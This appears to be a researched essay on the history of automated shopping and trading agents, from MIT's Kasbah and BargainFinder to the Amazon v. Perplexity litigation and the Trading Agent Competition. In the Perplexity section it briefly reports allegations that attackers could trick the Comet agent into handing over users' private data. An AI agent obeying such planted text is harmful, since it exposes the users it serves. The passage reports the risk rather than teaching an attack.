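Guests also traded face to face. The organisers chose not to forbid this because they wanted to see whether people would bypass the system. Many did at some point, but most trading still went through Kasbah. Agents could not detect these side deals, so anyone who sold a mug in person had to remember to delete the agent that was still trying to sell it.

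### Trust or technology?

Chavez and colleagues concluded that users' trust, more than AI technology, limited how sophisticated an agent could be. In their view, people will widely accept such agents only if they can easily understand and control what the agents do.

Much of the evidence came from an earlier test with playing cards. About ten students and one faculty member, all from Chavez's research group, spent two days buying and selling cards through agents, trying to build the best poker hand. Chavez and Maes first presented this test as evidence of demand for smarter agents. The testers wanted agents that reasoned more like people, and many would have preferred to let the agent choose even the desired price.

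A year later, Chavez's thesis drew a different lesson from it. Many testers had found the agents disappointingly simple, but when Chavez asked what to improve, most wanted more market information so that they could set prices better themselves. Chavez took this to mean that people want to stay in control and need to understand their agents. The testers also knew exactly how the agents changed their prices and used this to try to outwit one another, so the agents' predictability helped opponents as well as owners.

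The one-day trial is weak evidence for the conclusion about trust. Moukas, Guttman and Maes attribute that conclusion to interviews with participants, but Chavez acknowledges that the team conducted no formal survey. Every guest had the same three simple strategies to choose from, so nobody had a chance to reject a more sophisticated agent.

Chavez's thesis also gives a reason to doubt that technology mattered less. The trial had only nine goods because computers could not reliably compare descriptions written in ordinary language. Language models have largely removed that obstacle. *FaMA* (2025) describes an assistant for Facebook Marketplace that can extract the item and price limit from a request for a used iPhone 13 under $200 and run the search.

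Millions of people have since set up Meta's Muse, although they can't use a price curve to predict how it will haggle. But they approve each purchase, whereas the agents in the 1996 trial could commit their users without asking. Both cases fit the narrower claim that people want to be able either to predict what an agent will agree to or to approve the deal first.

### The campus trial

Kasbah@MIT opened on 3 February 1998 for members of the university to buy and sell books and music with real money. It kept the three price curves. Smith left out more complex strategies so that users could predict what their agents would do.

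In this version, agents needed the user's permission before making a deal, mainly because they might have found the wrong item. The software treated two titles as the same if they matched by more than about two thirds, which allowed for spelling mistakes but could also confuse "physics" with "psychics". Even when the titles matched exactly, the user might want to check the book's condition. But another buyer could take the book before the user replied.

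By May, 719 people had joined and created many agents, but they had completed so few trades that Smith calls the results "quantitatively inconclusive". Smith compares the site to classified ads, where most items never sell. A marketplace needs plenty of goods that many people want, and it can't easily attract those goods until it has buyers. The one-day trial avoided this problem by giving 171 people in one building the same nine kinds of goods.

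The software was slow too. With several hundred agents running, two agents could take several minutes to complete a deal, and web pages loaded more slowly as the number of agents grew. Users also disliked having to set up a separate agent for every CD.

Kasbah@MIT may have failed simply because it had too little worth buying, so its failure doesn't show that people refused to delegate. eBay already had a simpler bidding agent, which raised a user's bid, up to a maximum, whenever someone else bid more.

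### Broken deals and ratings

The campus system had no organisers' desk to complete abandoned trades, so it had to deal with people who backed out. Chavez's thesis had proposed letting users blacklist anyone who had let them down. A blacklist would protect the user who made it but wouldn't warn anyone else.

Kasbah@MIT shared the information instead, through what it called a Better Business Bureau. After a trade, each side could rate the other from 0 to 5. A user's reputation was the average of these ratings, and newcomers started at 3. Users could also set a minimum reputation, and their agents refused to deal with anyone below it.

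Smith points out two loopholes. A user with ratings of 5, 0 and 0 averages 1.67, and can return to 3 by opening a new account. Buying and selling counted towards the same score, so someone could build a good reputation by paying promptly for books, then use it to cheat buyers.

Zacharia (1999), in *Collaborative Reputation Mechanisms for Online Communities*, designed a replacement called Sporas. Newcomers start at the bottom of a scale that goes up to 3,000, so a bad reputation is never worse than a new one. Recent ratings count for more than old ones, and ratings from reputable users count for more than ratings from others. Leaving out a factor that slows changes near the top of the scale, and with a memory of about ten ratings, the rule is:

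change = (rater's reputation / 10) × (rating − own reputation / 3,000)

Ratings run from 0.1 to 1. If a user at 1,500 receives a perfect rating from someone at 3,000, their reputation rises by 300 × (1 − 0.5) = 150. The same rating from someone at 300 adds only 15, which makes praising yourself from fake accounts less useful. But if everyone started at 0, no rating would ever change anyone's reputation. Zacharia's simulations start users at 300.

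In one simulation, two unreliable users gave each other perfect ratings in every other trade. Their true scores were 900 and 600. Simple averaging gave them 1,781 and 1,921, while Zacharia's method gave them 619 and 960. Zacharia's results are much closer to the true scores, though they put the two users in the wrong order.

Zacharia and Maes (2000) acknowledge in *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms* that when everyone starts with the lowest reputation, honest newcomers get worse deals because nobody can tell them from cheats with new accounts. Sites can reduce this problem by checking people's real identities and keeping them private, as eBay and Amazon had begun to do.

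A reputation formula cannot account for complaints that users never submit. Zacharia collected 8.3 million eBay ratings, of which 98.9% were positive. In a survey, eBay users most often mentioned the fear of getting a bad rating in return for giving one. On Amazon's auction site, which used a scale of 1 to 5, only 72.2% of ratings were the maximum. Zacharia suggests that people criticise more freely when they can take off just one point, although the two sites may also have had different kinds of users.

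Kasbah@MIT attached reputations to agents' owners. This made sense because every agent ran the same code, and the owner wrote the description and delivered the goods. If an LLM agent misdescribes a bicycle or promises a meeting its user can't attend, a single rating does not show whether the user or the software was at fault.

By 1999 Zacharia had installed the new reputation system in MarketMaker, a similar MIT marketplace that still had very few users. The group had also begun work on Tete-a-Tete, in which a shopper's agent negotiates with shops' agents over delivery, warranties and other terms as well as price.

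## BargainFinder and how sellers answered shopping agents

Tete-a-Tete could only work if shops set up their own agents to negotiate with the shopper's. Some shops did not want to deal with agents at all. When Andersen Consulting released BargainFinder in 1995, several of the CD shops it visited blocked it. Other sellers accepted that shoppers would compare prices and began using programs to set their prices.

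### BargainFinder and Jango

A BargainFinder user entered an artist and an album. The program sent each of nine online shops the request a web browser would send, then listed the prices it received. The shops didn't have to install anything or sign an agreement. But every request came from one central site, so a shop could recognise BargainFinder and refuse to answer.

A third of the shops blocked all of BargainFinder's requests, according to Guttman and colleagues. One reason was that they did not want to compete on price alone, and a list of prices left out the other services on their websites. But about as many little-known shops asked Andersen Consulting to include them.

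If each of the nine shops was equally likely to be the cheapest, losing three meant missing the best price a third of the time. The loss was probably smaller, because shops with low prices had a reason to stay. A buyer willing to pay a little more for good service lost more than one who cared only about price, because the shops that competed on service had the most reason to leave. Crowston and MacInnes note in *The Effects of Market-Enabling Internet Agents on Competition and Prices* that BargainFinder was defunct by 2001.

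Jango, a later comparison agent, got around the blocks by sending its requests from each shopper's own web browser, so they looked like visits from ordinary customers. Guttman and colleagues call this "aggressive interoperability" and point out that it left shops with few options, because agents could read any public catalogue without the shop's consent. Jango also needed less hand-written code than BargainFinder because it learned to read a new shop's site from example replies. It succeeded on nearly half of the sites it tried.

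### eBay v. Bidder's Edge

The first major court case about a shopping agent involved Bidder's Edge, which used a central site, as BargainFinder did. It let people search more than a hundred online auction sites at once. In 1999 eBay allowed Bidder's Edge to collect its listings for 90 days while the two companies discussed a licence. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to query its site only when a user ran a search, but Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings regularly into its own database.

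The talks failed and Bidder's Edge kept copying. eBay blocked 169 internet addresses that it believed the company was using, so Bidder's Edge sent its requests through other computers. Bidder's Edge made about 100,000 requests a day, which eBay said was up to 1.53% of all the requests it received.

eBay sued for trespass to chattels, an old legal claim against people who interfere with someone else's movable property. The property here was eBay's servers. Bidder's Edge replied that the website was open to the public and that the load was tiny. In May 2000 Judge Ronald Whyte, of the federal court in northern California, sided with eBay. Whyte reasoned that eBay could attach conditions to the use of its machines, and that even a small share of their capacity was capacity eBay could no longer use. If the court allowed this, other companies would probably start copying too, and together they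 might slow the site for eBay's customers.

The ruling was only a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until a trial. It stopped Bidder's Edge from using a program to copy the auction database without permission, but not from using information it gathered in other ways. No appeals court reviewed it, because the companies settled in 2001. In 2003, the California Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* that unwanted electronic messages are not a trespass to chattels unless they damage a computer system or impair its working. An agent that opens a few pages for one shopper will rarely do either.

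Still, the order came too early for Bidder's Edge to benefit from any of this. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay, and it expected to lose a third of its users without them. It closed its site in early 2001.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, works much more like Jango. It includes an optional LLM agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the browser loads an Amazon page on the user's computer, and the Assistant sends screenshots of it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. According to a brief that the appeals court found consistent with both companies' descriptions, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

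Amazon's main complaint in its lawyer's letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), is that Perplexity disguised Comet as Google's Chrome browser, although Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves. When Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025, Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that got past the block. Kaba also argues that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option. For example, it didn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way to the customer. The letter cites reports that attackers could trick Comet into handing over private data. These are one side's allegations, but any agent that reads text written by strangers faces that last risk.

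Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Perplexity preferred to compare Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a shopper's address and card details at checkout. Perplexity also told the appeals court that Amazon was trying to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Neither comparison is exact, because a delivery app runs its own shopfront, which Comet does not, and Safari doesn't choose which product to buy.

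Amazon's case relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Amazon cited a 2016 case against Power Ventures, a company that collected people's social media accounts in one place. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Facebook could revoke that company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords. A district court accepted Amazon's argument in March 2026 and barred Comet from the site, but the appeals court suspended the ban before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

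On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the ban. It held that the Assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. It also held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's servers. The judges worried, too, that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

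Agents first sent requests from the shopper's own machine to get round BargainFinder's problem, and this later became a legal defence. It may not protect every agent. Meta's Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, which suggests that at least some of its requests come from Meta's computers. A court could treat those requests as access by Meta.

The judges limited their decision to this one law and the facts before them. In a footnote they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. That is awkward for users, since they are the ones who accepted those terms. Commenting on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against shoppers. He notes that people can't check the terms of every website they visit, but also that Amazon had made its wishes very clear.

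In August Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision weakened site owners' power to set terms for agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026). The court refused on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion as saying that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

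On 21 September, Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). That left the hacking claim badly weakened and the contract claim undecided. The accusation could matter because evidence that Comet doesn't work the way the judges thought might change the result.

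### What marketplaces allow

Amazon began blocking Muse the evening before it filed that complaint, after Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon told users who sent Muse to the site that an unauthorised agent breached the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Constantin reports that Amazon also objects to agents bypassing its personalised pages and showing people products without regard to their shopping history. The CD shops had a similar complaint about BargainFinder. Amazon's personalised pages also help it to sell, however.

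Amazon's restrictions go beyond agents that buy. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Amazon added bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral to its robots.txt file. This file lists the bots a site's owner wants to keep out, but bots can ignore it. By November, Amazon had also listed the program that ChatGPT uses to fetch live information (Modern Retail, 2025).

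Amazon also runs its own agents. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes one, "Buy for Me", which buys goods from other retailers inside Amazon's app. By the standard Amazon applies to Perplexity and Meta, that agent should identify itself and leave any retailer that objects. PYMNTS adds that Amazon has signalled it may work with outside agents in future, so its objection is mainly to agents it has no agreement with.

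Other marketplaces vary in how they treat agents. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has banned "buy-for-me agents" and similar tools that lack its permission. eBay now uses a contract to claim the control it once sought through trespass law. Walmart and Shopify are helping Meta design its protocol for agents. Facebook Marketplace allows Muse, but Meta owns both. To compare prices across all these sites, a shopper would currently need an agent that some of them forbid.

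### Shops that reprice by program

Sellers who can't keep comparison agents out, or don't want to, can respond by changing their prices. In *Shopbots and Pricebots* (1999), Amy Greenwald and Jeffrey Kephart modelled shops that use programs to set prices. In their model, several shops sell an identical product. Some buyers use a comparison agent and buy from the cheapest shop. The others pick a shop at random and buy if the price is within their limit. They tried several pricing rules. In the one that produces price wars, each shop in turn picks the price that would earn it the most if its rivals' prices stayed the same.

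Suppose five shops sell a CD that costs each of them 10, and 100 buyers will each pay up to 20 for it. Half the buyers use an agent that finds the lowest price, and the other half choose a shop at random. Each shop then gets 10 of the random buyers at any price up to 20, and the cheapest shop also gets the 50 agent users. The shops take turns setting prices. On its turn, a shop can undercut its lowest-priced rival by one cent and sell 60 CDs, or charge 20 and sell 10.

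| Lowest rival price | Profit from undercutting by one cent | Profit from charging 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20.00 | 599.40 | 100 |
| 15.00 | 299.40 | 100 |
| 12.00 | 119.40 | 100 |
| 11.50 | 89.40 | 100 |

Undercutting is profitable until the price falls to about 11.67. The next shop then gives up on the agent users and goes back to 20. The others follow one at a time until the last shop has all its rivals at 20. That shop charges 19.99 and wins every agent user, and prices start falling again.

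In general, for *S* shops with cost *c*, buyers who will pay up to *v*, and a share *w* of buyers who use agents, the fall stops at roughly

lowest price = *c* + (*v* − *c*) × (1 − *w*) / (1 − *w* + *S* × *w*)

With five shops, the lowest price in the cycle is 16.43 if 10% of buyers use agents and 10.22 if 90% do. The price would fall to cost and stay there if every buyer used an agent, and every shop would charge 20 if none did. The cycle needs both kinds of buyer, because a shop that raises its price can still sell to those who choose a shop at random.

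For the same reason, no set of fixed prices is a Nash equilibrium when both kinds of buyer are present. A seller can gain by undercutting the lowest price if it is well above cost, or by charging 20 to the random buyers if all prices are at or near cost. Economists call the resulting cycle of price cuts and increases an Edgeworth cycle. It predates software, and petrol prices in some Canadian and Australian cities have followed it.

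While prices are falling, the shops stay within a few cents of one another, so people without agents benefit too. But an agent that compares shops perfectly can still buy at a bad time. A user who shops just after the reset pays nearly 20 for a CD that will soon cost 12, and would do better with an agent that waits.

The model assumes that shops never look ahead. A shop that expected its rivals to respond to each price cut would have less reason to make one, and pricing programs that learn this may keep prices high instead of undercutting each other. Real shops also differ in service and reputation, so undercutting is less effective than it would be if shops selling identical CDs differed only in price.

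### A biology book for $23 million

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen described two real sellers whose pricing rules reacted only to each other. Someone in his laboratory had tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies starting at $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper priced at $1,730,045.91.

Eisen followed the two new copies and found that each seller updated its price once a day. The seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Bordeebook then set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. Over one full round, either price therefore grew by a factor of

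0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

or nearly 27% a day. After *n* rounds a starting price has grown by 1.2684ⁿ, which has no upper limit. On 8 April bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95. Ten rounds multiply that by about 10.78, which gives the peak of $23,698,655.93 that Eisen recorded on 18 April. Starting from an ordinary price of $135, the two rules would have needed about 51 days to get there.

Profnath's rule makes sense if it had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut its competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have one. Bordeebook had a longer record of good ratings, so it could hope that some buyers would pay extra for a trusted seller. If one did, it could buy profnath's copy to fill the order and keep the markup as profit.

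Neither rule is foolish by itself, but together they make prices rise forever if the product of their multipliers is above 1, or fall towards zero if it is below 1. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, any markup above about 0.17% by the other seller was enough to make prices rise.

A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the increases. The shops in Greenwald and Kephart's model never charge more than 20 because they know what buyers will pay, whereas these two programs used no information about buyers. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's, with the same markup, fell to $134.97. A comparison agent would have avoided the inflated prices by finding a used copy, but an agent told to buy the cheapest new copy, with no spending limit, could have bought at those prices.

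### Who pays the agent

BargainFinder was free to users and had no agreement with the shops, so the shops lost little by blocking it. An agent's maker can win more acceptance from shops by bringing them customers on terms they like, or by selling them a place in the results. Google's product search listed shops for free for years. In 2012 Google limited the American version to shops that paid, and it did not bring back free listings until 2020. During those years, a user looking for the cheapest offer saw only the cheapest one from a paying shop.

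Muse's subscriptions give Meta a reason to please users, but they don't remove its interest in the fees it plans to charge businesses.

Suppose one shop sells a television for 300 and pays no fee, while another sells it for 310 and pays the agent's maker 5%. If the agent recommends the second shop, the maker earns 15.50 instead of nothing, and the user pays 10 more. The user is unlikely to catch this at an approval step, because the checkout page shows the right television and the right total but not the offers the agent left out.

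## The Trading Agent Competition's travel game

A comparison agent such as BargainFinder looks for one product at a time. A trip is harder to buy because a flight is of little use without a hotel room at the destination. In 2000, Peter Wurman of North Carolina State University and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan led a group that built the Trading Agent Competition, a tournament around this problem. Teams entered 22 programs, and eight reached the final in Boston that July.

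### Eight clients and 28 auctions

*The First International Trading Agent Competition* (Stone and Greenwald, 2000) describes the rules and 12 of the entries. Stone and Greenwald were not neutral observers, since their own teams' programs came first and second.

Each program acted as a travel agent for eight clients, who all wanted to visit Boston during the same five days. Eight programs competed in each 15-minute game, so each game had 64 clients. Each program had access only to its own clients' preferences and had to use 28 simultaneous auctions.

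| Goods | Auctions | How the sale worked |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 8 | Unlimited supply at a posted price. It started between $250 and $400 and moved up or down at random, by up to $10 at a time. |
| Hotel rooms | 8 | Two hotels, four nights, 16 rooms in each auction. The 16 highest bids won, and all paid the 16th-highest bid. |
| Entertainment tickets | 12 | Three events, four nights. Programs started with some tickets and traded them in continuous double auctions. |

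A client with a complete trip was worth

utility = 1,000 − travel penalty + hotel bonus + entertainment bonus

A client's utility fell by 100 for each day that the arrival or departure was off the client's ideal date. Staying in the better hotel added a bonus of between 50 and 150. Each event the client attended added between 0 and 200, but a client could attend only one event a night and could not attend the same event twice. A client without a complete trip had a utility of zero. The program's score was its clients' total utility minus what it had spent.

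In game 3070, for example, ATTac, the program written by Stone's team at AT&T Labs, had a client who wanted to arrive on day 4 and leave on day 5. That left time for either a baseball game worth 157 or a play worth 177. ATTac brought the client a day early to fit in both, at a penalty of 100, and booked the cheaper hotel. The utility was 1,000 − 100 + 157 + 177 = 1,234, which was 57 more than the best one-night trip in the same hotel, before counting the cost of the extra night. ATTac also sent four other clients home a day earlier than they wanted, at a penalty of 100 each.

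The eight clients' utilities came to 9,443. ATTac spent $5,364 and earned $75 by selling tickets, so its score was

9,443 − 5,364 + 75 = 4,154

Stone, Littman and colleagues (2001), in *ATTac-2000*, regard anything from 3,000 to 4,000 as a good score.

Even dividing the purchases among clients took some calculation. Suppose one client values a concert at 90 and a play at 80, another values them at 175 and 150, and the program has one ticket to each event. If the program gives the first client the concert and the second the play, the total is 240. Swapping the tickets raises it to 255. ATTac and RoxyBot, the program from Greenwald's team, found the best possible allocation in all 13 of their games on the day of the final. The other six finalists achieved between 96.7% and 99.6% of the best possible utility.

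### The $1,000 hotel bid

In the practice rounds, a few programs bid about $1,000 for each hotel room. This was reasonable because a program that had already paid for a client's flights would lose the value of the whole trip if it failed to get a room, which made the room worth about $1,000. These programs always got their rooms and generally beat their competitors. They paid far less than they had bid because the 16th-highest bid set the price.

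Most of the other teams noticed and did the same in the final stages. The same rooms then often drew more than 16 very high bids. Prices soared in the last moments of the game, and many scores turned negative.

An example with invented numbers shows how suddenly this happens. Suppose each client's one-night trip is worth $1,100, the flights cost $650, and every program wants four rooms in the same hotel. Some programs bid $1,000 for each room, and the rest bid $150.

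| Programs bidding $1,000 | Bids of $1,000 | Price of a room | Result per client with a room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $150 | +300 |
| 3 | 12 | $150 | +300 |
| 4 | 16 | $1,000 | −550 |
| 5 | 20 | $1,000 | −550 |

Three programs can bid $1,000 without paying more for their rooms, but if a fourth does the same, all four lose money. With five, there are 20 high bids for 16 rooms, so four clients get no room, and their programs lose the full $650 already spent on each client's flights. A program that lowered its bids alone at this point would lose its rooms, and its loss per client would rise from $550 to $650. The programs made their mistake earlier, when they bought flights for a night that everybody wanted.

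Longer trips were riskier still, because ATTac bid the value of the whole trip for each night's room and could pay that value twice on a two-night stay. Its designers accepted this risk because missing a single night would have made the trip worthless.

ATTac reduced the risk. It used earlier games to predict hotels' closing prices, and chose other nights or the other hotel before it bought any flights. In the last two games of the final, when some popular hotels closed at over $400, ATTac avoided them better than its closest rivals. It also downloaded its opponents' names from the competition's website and checked how many usually bid high. If fewer than three did, it ignored its price predictions, because two programs could fill a hotel only if all 16 of their clients stayed there on the same night. Some people at the competition questioned whether looking up opponents this way was ethical.

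Stone and colleagues later ran ATTac against seven altered copies of itself. Each copy either bid high without predicting closing prices or bid only $50 above the current price. When all seven bid high, ATTac scored 9,526 more points a game than they did, mostly because they bought so many overpriced rooms. When only two bid high, ATTac beat those two by just 209 points a game, a difference that was not statistically significant.

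However, ATTac's designers acknowledge that eight unaltered copies of it would all choose the same rooms and lose heavily. RoxyBot and Aster, which came second and third, limited how many rooms they sought in any one hotel. That approach still works when every program uses it, but it sends some clients to less desirable rooms even when prices stay low.

Real hotels usually post their prices, so a traveller's agent is unlikely to face this kind of auction. But the order of purchases still matters, because a user who approves a non-refundable flight before the agent has found a room will find it much harder to refuse an expensive hotel.

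Some teams looked for exploits as well. The designers of T1, a Swedish entry, registered several programs and found that one could make enormous sums by selling tickets to another at absurd prices, because the game gave every program unlimited credit. The organisers banned this. EZAgent bought more rooms than it needed so that its rivals could not complete their trips, but it paid so much for them that its own results suffered, and its designer disabled the feature for the semi-finals.

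### Bidding at the last moment

In 2000 a flight's price was as likely to fall as to rise, so a program lost nothing on average by waiting to buy flights until it knew which hotel rooms it was likely to get. An early hotel bid pushed up the price, revealed demand to rivals, and could not be withdrawn. Most programs therefore placed their serious bids in the last few minutes or seconds, much as Kaplan's program had waited in the Santa Fe tournament.

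The organisers had tried to prevent this by closing a hotel auction early if nobody bid for about a minute, but programs entered tiny bids at intervals to keep the auctions open.

Waiting until late in the game to buy was risky when the server was slow. One round of calculating and bidding took ATTac from 10 seconds to over a minute. In the practice games, it started its final purchases 50 seconds before the end and sometimes bought the flights but missed the hotel auctions. Largely for this reason, seven of its 88 practice scores were negative. Its designers then had it measure how long its rounds were taking and start its final purchases when there was time for two rounds. After that, it always completed at least one.

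The economists Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels studied last-minute bidding by people on eBay and Amazon. eBay's auctions ended at a fixed time, while Amazon extended an auction by ten minutes whenever a new winning bid arrived. On both sites, the winner paid about as much as the second-highest bidder had offered, so the textbook advice was to bid once, for the amount the item was worth to you. According to Stone and Greenwald, Roth and Ockenfels showed that this advice can fail on eBay, where an equilibrium strategy is to bid low early and then bid higher at the last possible moment, when rivals have no time to respond. On Amazon, rivals always had time to respond, so in equilibrium everyone would bid their true value before the scheduled end. Roth and Ockenfels also found that, in practice, late bids were more common on eBay than on Amazon.

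Stone and Greenwald considered using Amazon's rule for the hotel auctions. It would have encouraged programs to bid earlier and reveal more about demand, but tournament games have to end on time.

The organisers found another solution for 2001, which Wellman, Greenwald and colleagues (2002) describe in *The 2001 Trading Agent Competition*. They shortened the game to 12 minutes and closed one randomly chosen hotel auction at the end of each minute from the fourth to the eleventh. Since any open auction might be the next to close, a program had to keep a serious bid in each one it needed rooms from.

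They also made flights more expensive over time. Each price change was a random number between −10 and an upper limit, which rose during the game:

upper limit = 10 + (*x* − 10) × *t* / 720

Here *t* is the number of seconds since the start, and *x* is a secret number between 10 and 90, drawn separately for each flight. If *x* is 50, the average price change is zero at the start, $10 halfway through and $20 at the end. Agents that delayed buying flights to learn more about hotels now paid more on average.

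Programs still waited, but only until the end of each minute. The rule had replaced one deadline with eight, and programs could use the information from each closing price before the next deadline.

### Two opposite strategies in 2001

The two leading programs in the 2001 final used very different strategies. The new version of ATTac monitored every price and revised its bids each minute, while livingagents, from a German software company, made nearly all its decisions at the start.

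*Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions* (Stone, Schapire and colleagues, 2011) explains how ATTac bid for hotel rooms. ATTac learned from earlier games to estimate how likely a room's price was to rise by more than each of 50 amounts, given the current prices, the time left and, in the final stages, who was playing. These estimates gave a probability for each possible closing price, and ATTac drew many sets of prices according to these probabilities. To bid on a room, it calculated its best possible profit with and without that room for each set of prices, and bid the average difference.

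In an example of the method, a camera alone is worth $50 to the user, a flash alone $10 and the two together $100. The agent has to bid for the flash before it knows what the camera will cost.

| Camera price | Probability | Best profit with the flash | Best profit without it | Value of the flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 25% | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| $70 | 50% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| $95 | 25% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

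The bid is 0.25 × 50 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.25 × 10 = $30. The flash is still worth $10 when the camera costs $95 because the agent would keep the flash and not buy the camera. An agent that used only the average camera price, $68.75, would bid $31.25, so considering each price separately hardly changes the bid in this example.

livingagents did none of this. Fritschi and Dorer, its designers, explain in *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering for Successful TAC Participation* that it combined the opening flight prices with average hotel prices from earlier rounds, chose the best trip for each client and bought the flights immediately. It then bid high enough for the hotels to be sure of getting them. After that it paid no attention to flights or hotels and traded only entertainment tickets.

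livingagents won the 24-game final with an average of 3,670 points, against 3,622 for ATTac. This is too close to show which was better. From one game to the next, each program's score typically varied by more than 600 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 48. Wellman and colleagues also estimated how much the random choice of clients had affected the scores. Adjusting for it puts ATTac ahead, by 3,664 to 3,604.

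Livingagents did surprisingly well given its poor price estimates. A room in the better hotel on the third night cost an average of $174 in the main preliminary round but only $86 in the final. Most of its opponents avoided rooms that were becoming expensive, which kept prices low and steady for everyone, including livingagents, which didn't monitor them. If all eight programs had used its strategy, they would have bid up the same rooms, as the high bidders had in 2000. Fritschi and Dorer think livingagents would most likely have failed completely in the previous year's competition.

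### Forecasting hotel prices

After the 2002 competition, Wellman, Reeves and colleagues asked the entrants how their programs had predicted hotel prices at the start of each game (*Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition*, 2004). Sixteen of the 19 teams replied, and 13 of their programs had used explicit predictions. The researchers compared these predictions with the actual prices in 60 games from the semi-finals and final.

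Most programs used average prices from earlier games. ATTac and kavayaH, an entry from Oracle India, used machine learning. Walverine, from the researchers' own team, used economic theory and no past prices at all. It started with a guess at every room price and calculated how many rooms its own eight clients and 56 typical clients would want. It then adjusted each price by

new price = old price + step × (rooms wanted − 16)

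and repeated this up to 300 times, until demand roughly matched the 16 rooms available.

A prediction can be scored by its distance from the actual prices, but the researchers also measured how much value a program would lose by relying on it. Suppose one trip is worth 500 before hotel costs and another 480. A program that predicts hotel costs of 100 and 120 picks the first trip. If the actual costs are 200 and 90, the first trip yields 300 and the second would have yielded 390, so the bad prediction loses 90. The researchers averaged this loss over all the kinds of client the game could produce.

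Walverine's average loss was 38.0 per client, and the version of ATTac's predictor trained in 2001 did about as well. Only these two beat the best fixed set of prices the researchers could find with hindsight.

The three programs that used flight prices made the most accurate predictions, taking both measures together. Cheap flights attract travellers to particular days, which makes hotels more expensive on those days. Removing flight-price information from Walverine raised its average loss to 47.9, while removing what it knew about its own clients raised the loss only to 38.6.

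In separate tests with versions of Walverine, each one-point reduction in the loss per client came with a score 9 to 12 points higher. By that measure, using flight prices was worth roughly 90 to 115 points a game, which was useful but did not decide the tournament. Walverine finished fifth in the final and kavayaH seventh. The winner, WhiteBear, started from plain historical averages and updated them during the game. ATTac was eliminated in the semi-finals. Its newer predictor was much less accurate than its 2001 version, probably because of a software bug.

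The comparison covers only opening predictions, so it may undervalue programs such as WhiteBear that focused on updating them. It also casts doubt on the value of ATTac's elaborate price ranges. ATTac's designers found no overall advantage over using average prices, and in tests with RoxyBot and Walverine, bids based on averages did better.

RoxyBot's team eventually found a better use for price ranges. *RoxyBot-06* (Greenwald, Lee and Naroditskiy, 2014) describes a program that generates many possible sets of prices and looks for the combination of bids with the highest average profit across them. The older method worked out a separate bid for each item. In simplified test games, the new method did best or close to best. It also won the 2006 competition, but by only 0.22 points out of 4,032, after 165 games. Greenwald and colleagues attribute that win to a minor change after the first day,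 which let RoxyBot bid for flights twice a minute instead of once. The test games are therefore much better evidence for the method than the competition win.

### Did the agents get better?

Wellman and colleagues concluded that the 2001 entrants had made substantial progress and that online trading was a viable field for highly autonomous agents. One sign of this progress is that a simple program, which the organisers left unchanged throughout the preliminary rounds, fell in the rankings as the teams improved their own programs under the same rules.

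Comparisons between years are less reliable. The organisers entered the 2000 version of ATTac again in 2001, changing only one line of its code so that it placed all its bids before the first hotel closed. It came 13th of 19 in the main preliminary round, but it had no way to use the new information that arrived each minute.

Fritschi and Dorer point out that the eighth-placed program scored 34% of the winner's total in 2000 and 78% in 2001. The new hotel rules may account for much of this rise, because they made disastrous last-minute prices less likely. The figure rose to 90% in 2002 but had fallen to 66% by 2006. The winning score also fell, from 3,670 in 2001 to 3,413 in 2002, although the rules had stayed the same. Stronger opponents can make points harder to earn, so the lower score does not prove that the programs were worse.

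Greenwald and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by measuring how close hotel prices came to the levels that would balance supply and demand. Prices moved further from those levels in 2003, when many teams were busy with a new supply chain game, and closer in 2004 and 2005. They moved away again in 2006, when fewer teams took part. The researchers see a general movement towards balanced prices, but the evidence for a trend is weak because it covers only five years and prices moved the other way in two of them.

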